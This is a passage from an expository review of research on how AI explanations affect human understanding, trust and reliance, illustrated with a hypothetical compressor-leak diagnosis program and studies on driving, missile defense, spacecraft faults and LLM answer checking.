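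The program can help the engineer notice such a mistake by reporting how certain it is of each step. The National Academies distinguish uncertainty about the data, about what the data mean, about what will happen next, and about whether an action will work. For the compressor, the program could be unsure whether the gauge is accurate, whether there is a leak, how much time is left, or whether tightening the joint will stop the leak. If it reports only that it is "80 percent confident", the engineer can't tell which of these to investigate.

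### Experiments with explanations at each level

Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, tested explanations of how an automated car had interpreted the road. They showed 340 licensed US drivers six short videos in which the car did something unexpected, such as stopping abruptly. One group got no explanation. Each of the other six groups got explanations at one of three levels (perception, comprehension or projection), either as text or as text with a voice. For one video, the perception caption was "Running pedestrian detected." The comprehension version added that the pedestrian intended to cross the street, and the projection version added a 90 percent risk of hitting the pedestrian. The researchers froze each video partway through and asked one question about each level.

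All three levels of explanation raised the drivers' scores compared with no explanation, but the differences between the levels were not significant. The drivers may have worked out whatever an explanation left out, since the videos were short and the drivers had nothing else to do. Some captions may also have nearly given away an answer. A driver who has just read "Running pedestrian detected" can name the road user in front of the car without understanding much about the scene.

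Drivers trusted the car most with comprehension explanations, which also produced a higher mental workload than perception explanations or no explanation. But in all six videos the car was responding to something real, so the experiment couldn't show whether drivers would have noticed a misreading. The same explanations might also increase trust in a car that misreads the road.

Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey (2022), in *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, measured performance in a game in which 180 people defended cities from missiles, some of which were not heading for a city. In some sessions, an aiming program that made the right decision 80 percent of the time helped the players. Each group of 30 saw one of six visual explanations, two for each of three levels of transparency. At each level, one explanation was *descriptive*,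 giving players information for their own decision, and the other was *prescriptive*, guiding them toward a particular choice.

Daronnat and colleagues conclude that descriptive displays helped more than prescriptive ones, although one sentence in their discussion states the opposite. When players aimed for themselves, two of the descriptive displays each raised the proportion of hits that were on real threats by 0.05 compared with unaided play. One showed each missile's path, and the other numbered the missiles by priority. A prescriptive display that marked threats and non-threats with colored shapes lowered that proportion by 0.01. Another prescriptive display, which showed the order in which the program would aim, lowered the proportion of threats that players hit by 0.09.

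The two categories don't fully explain these results. A third prescriptive display, which put larger squares around more urgent threats, did as well as the missile paths on a score that combined both measures. The priority numbers also showed players what to shoot first, so they could equally count as prescriptive. The path display most clearly describes the situation, because players could see where a missile was heading and judge the danger themselves. The equivalent for the compressor would be a graph of the oil level and pressure over the past few hours, with no instruction to tighten the joint.

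Some displays improved play, but players' ratings of their own situation awareness did not differ significantly between displays. The experiment therefore does not show that better understanding caused the improvement.

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator study of how the type of explanation affects performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference. Measuring all five can show whether the explanation people prefer is also the one that helps them most. The driving study did not measure performance, and the missile game did not measure preference.

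### Detail and gist

Suppose the program writes, "Oil level down 2 liters in four hours, pressure falling with it." An experienced engineer would conclude that the machine is losing oil and that the pump may be working properly. A trainee might understand only that two readings are low, and the captain only that the engine room has a problem. "Oil leak, four engine starts left" would give the captain what Broniatowski calls the gist, but it would give the engineer no evidence to check.

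*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) argues that whether an explanation produces understanding depends on what the recipient already knows. It distinguishes *functional* understanding, which is enough to use something, from *structural* understanding of how and why it works. Someone with a functional understanding of a light switch knows that flipping it turns on the bulb, while someone with a structural understanding also knows that the switch closes a circuit and can apply this to other circuits. The captain can use the figure of four engine starts to plan the next hour, but would need a more structural understanding to know whether topping up the oil would allow the compressor to refill the tanks.

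More detail doesn't necessarily help a person understand the situation. Sokol and Flach quote the vision researcher David Marr, who argued that nobody can understand how birds fly by studying only their feathers, because the feathers make sense only to someone who understands aerodynamics. Similarly, a complete list of the night's readings would not help a trainee who doesn't know how a leak affects a compressor. A general statement such as "leaks lower the pressure" would teach the trainee something about all compressors but wouldn't help them find this leak.

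Experience also affects how people respond to an AI system. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, student controllers reported a greater impact of AI on their work than experienced controllers did, and were more willing to use it. The study cites earlier work in which experienced users began with less trust and demanded clearer explanations. These are differences in attitude, so they don't show whether the two groups understood the same explanation differently. A novice and a computer scientist would rank Broniatowski's two classifiers in opposite orders, which illustrates such a difference but doesn't show how common it is.

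Long explanations also take time to read. The National Academies call explanations that recount an AI system's whole thought process "soliloquies", which can contain more than people want and rely on kinds of reasoning they don't understand. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review, found that giving people several types of explanation at once could increase their mental load. Another review, *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reports that teams often prefer an AI system that doesn't explain itself continuously, and that explanations work better when something specific prompts them, such as low confidence or a risky action.

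The National Academies therefore separate what people need during an event from what they need afterward. When time is short, people rely mainly on a display of what the system is doing, while a fuller explanation helps them understand the system better the next time. During the alarm, the program could show the leak, the falling oil level and the time left, and leave the fuller explanation for the morning. But the short version has to include any doubt that could change what the engineer does. If it leaves out that the camera is offline, the engineer may assume the program has camera images of the oil on the deck.

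### Plausible explanations of wrong answers

If the pump is failing and the program reports a leak, a fluent explanation may make the engineer less likely to notice the mistake. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite work that calls this effect *adversarial helpfulness*. The National Academies report that even explanations that add no meaningful new information can lead people to rely too much on a system. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) summarizes research on language models that found people were sensitive to whether a model's responses were consistent, but less sensitive to whether they were correct. The engineer could therefore easily miss a wrong diagnosis if its explanation is consistent.

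Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to check the answer. They recruited high school graduates and gave them problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. There were five groups of 25, with these results in percent:

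| What participants saw with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Answer and the model's written reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| Answer and a summary of that reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7 | 46.9 |

Palod and colleagues call written reasoning and one-sided arguments "persuasive but not informative", which is a stronger claim than these figures support. People accepted many more right answers when shown either one, and written reasoning did not lead them to accept more wrong ones. Seeing arguments both for and against an answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, but only by about seven judgments in a hundred, which could be chance.

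Participants rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0 percent of cases, although a different model had written the argument after the answer was given. They gave that rating to DeepSeek R1's own written reasoning in only 56.5 percent of cases. When they found the written reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7 percent of the answers, and 43.9 percent of those were wrong, so feeling that they had understood was a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

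The effect of an explanation also depends on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, first had 27 people solve visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a pattern. The participants answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer, and finally saw an explanation in words or as a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when they saw the answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8 percent, after the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed when they saw the answer, from 3.66 to 3.61, but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

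In a second experiment with similar puzzles, 100 people were divided into five groups, four of which had help from an AI system that was wrong on four puzzles out of ten. People who saw a written explanation corrected 16.2 percent of the system's errors, while those who saw a probability for each option corrected 37.5 percent. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and the explanations and probabilities came from different models.

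Written explanations did much better in the third experiment, in which 80 people answered verbal logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI system was again wrong on four questions out of ten. Participants who saw its explanations were right 72.5 percent of the time, compared with 48.5 percent for those who saw only its answers. They also corrected more of its errors, though still fewer than half (47.5 percent, compared with 27.5 percent).

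Explanations may have helped more with logical arguments than with visual patterns because a reader can check each step of an argument against the wording of the question. The experiments also used different language models, which may explain part of the difference. If explanations help because people can check them, the engineer should catch a mistake more easily from "the oil level has fallen by 2 liters" than from "the vibration resembles that of a leaking compressor", because the engineer can measure the oil.

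### Showing rivals and uncertainty

An explanation can also compare the verdict with alternatives. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 628 people that tested explanations contrasting the AI's choice with one a person would be likely to make. Compared with one-sided explanations, these improved people's ability to make such decisions on their own, without reducing the accuracy of their decisions. If an engineer is likely to blame the gauge, the program could explain that a faulty gauge would account for the low reading but not for the oil on the deck. The engineer might then look for a second symptom next time, even without the program.

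Spacecraft diagnosis is the closest parallel to the compressor. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, had people diagnose simulated faults with an AI assistant called Daphne. Daphne described the likelihood of its diagnoses in qualitative terms in one session and gave numerical likelihoods with detailed justifications in the other. People did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the numbers and justifications helped especially in those cases. Because Daphne gave both together, the experiment doesn't show which of them helped.

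In an earlier experiment that the National Academies describe, Mercado and colleagues (2016) measured the effect of showing people an AI agent's reasoning, and then the effect of also showing its uncertainty. Adding the reasoning to the display increased how often people correctly followed the agent's advice by 11 percent and how often they correctly rejected it by 12 percent. Adding the uncertainty as well increased correct rejection by a further 14 percent but correct acceptance by only 2 percent, so it mainly helped people notice when the agent was wrong.

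This works only if the stated uncertainty reflects how often the system is wrong, which the confidence figures that Torrielli and colleagues got from activation oracles did not. Warnings on every diagnosis could also make people reject correct diagnoses, which would reduce their reliance on the system without improving their judgment.

A comparison of explanations can also mislead if it leaves out the right one, as the rules for weighted abduction left out the failing pump. An engineer who sees odds of 6 to 1 in favor of a leak over a faulty sensor could easily conclude that a leak is almost certain. The display should therefore state what each hypothesis predicts. If it says that a leak would lower the oil level, the engineer can measure the oil, find that none is missing, and start looking for a fault that isn't on the list.
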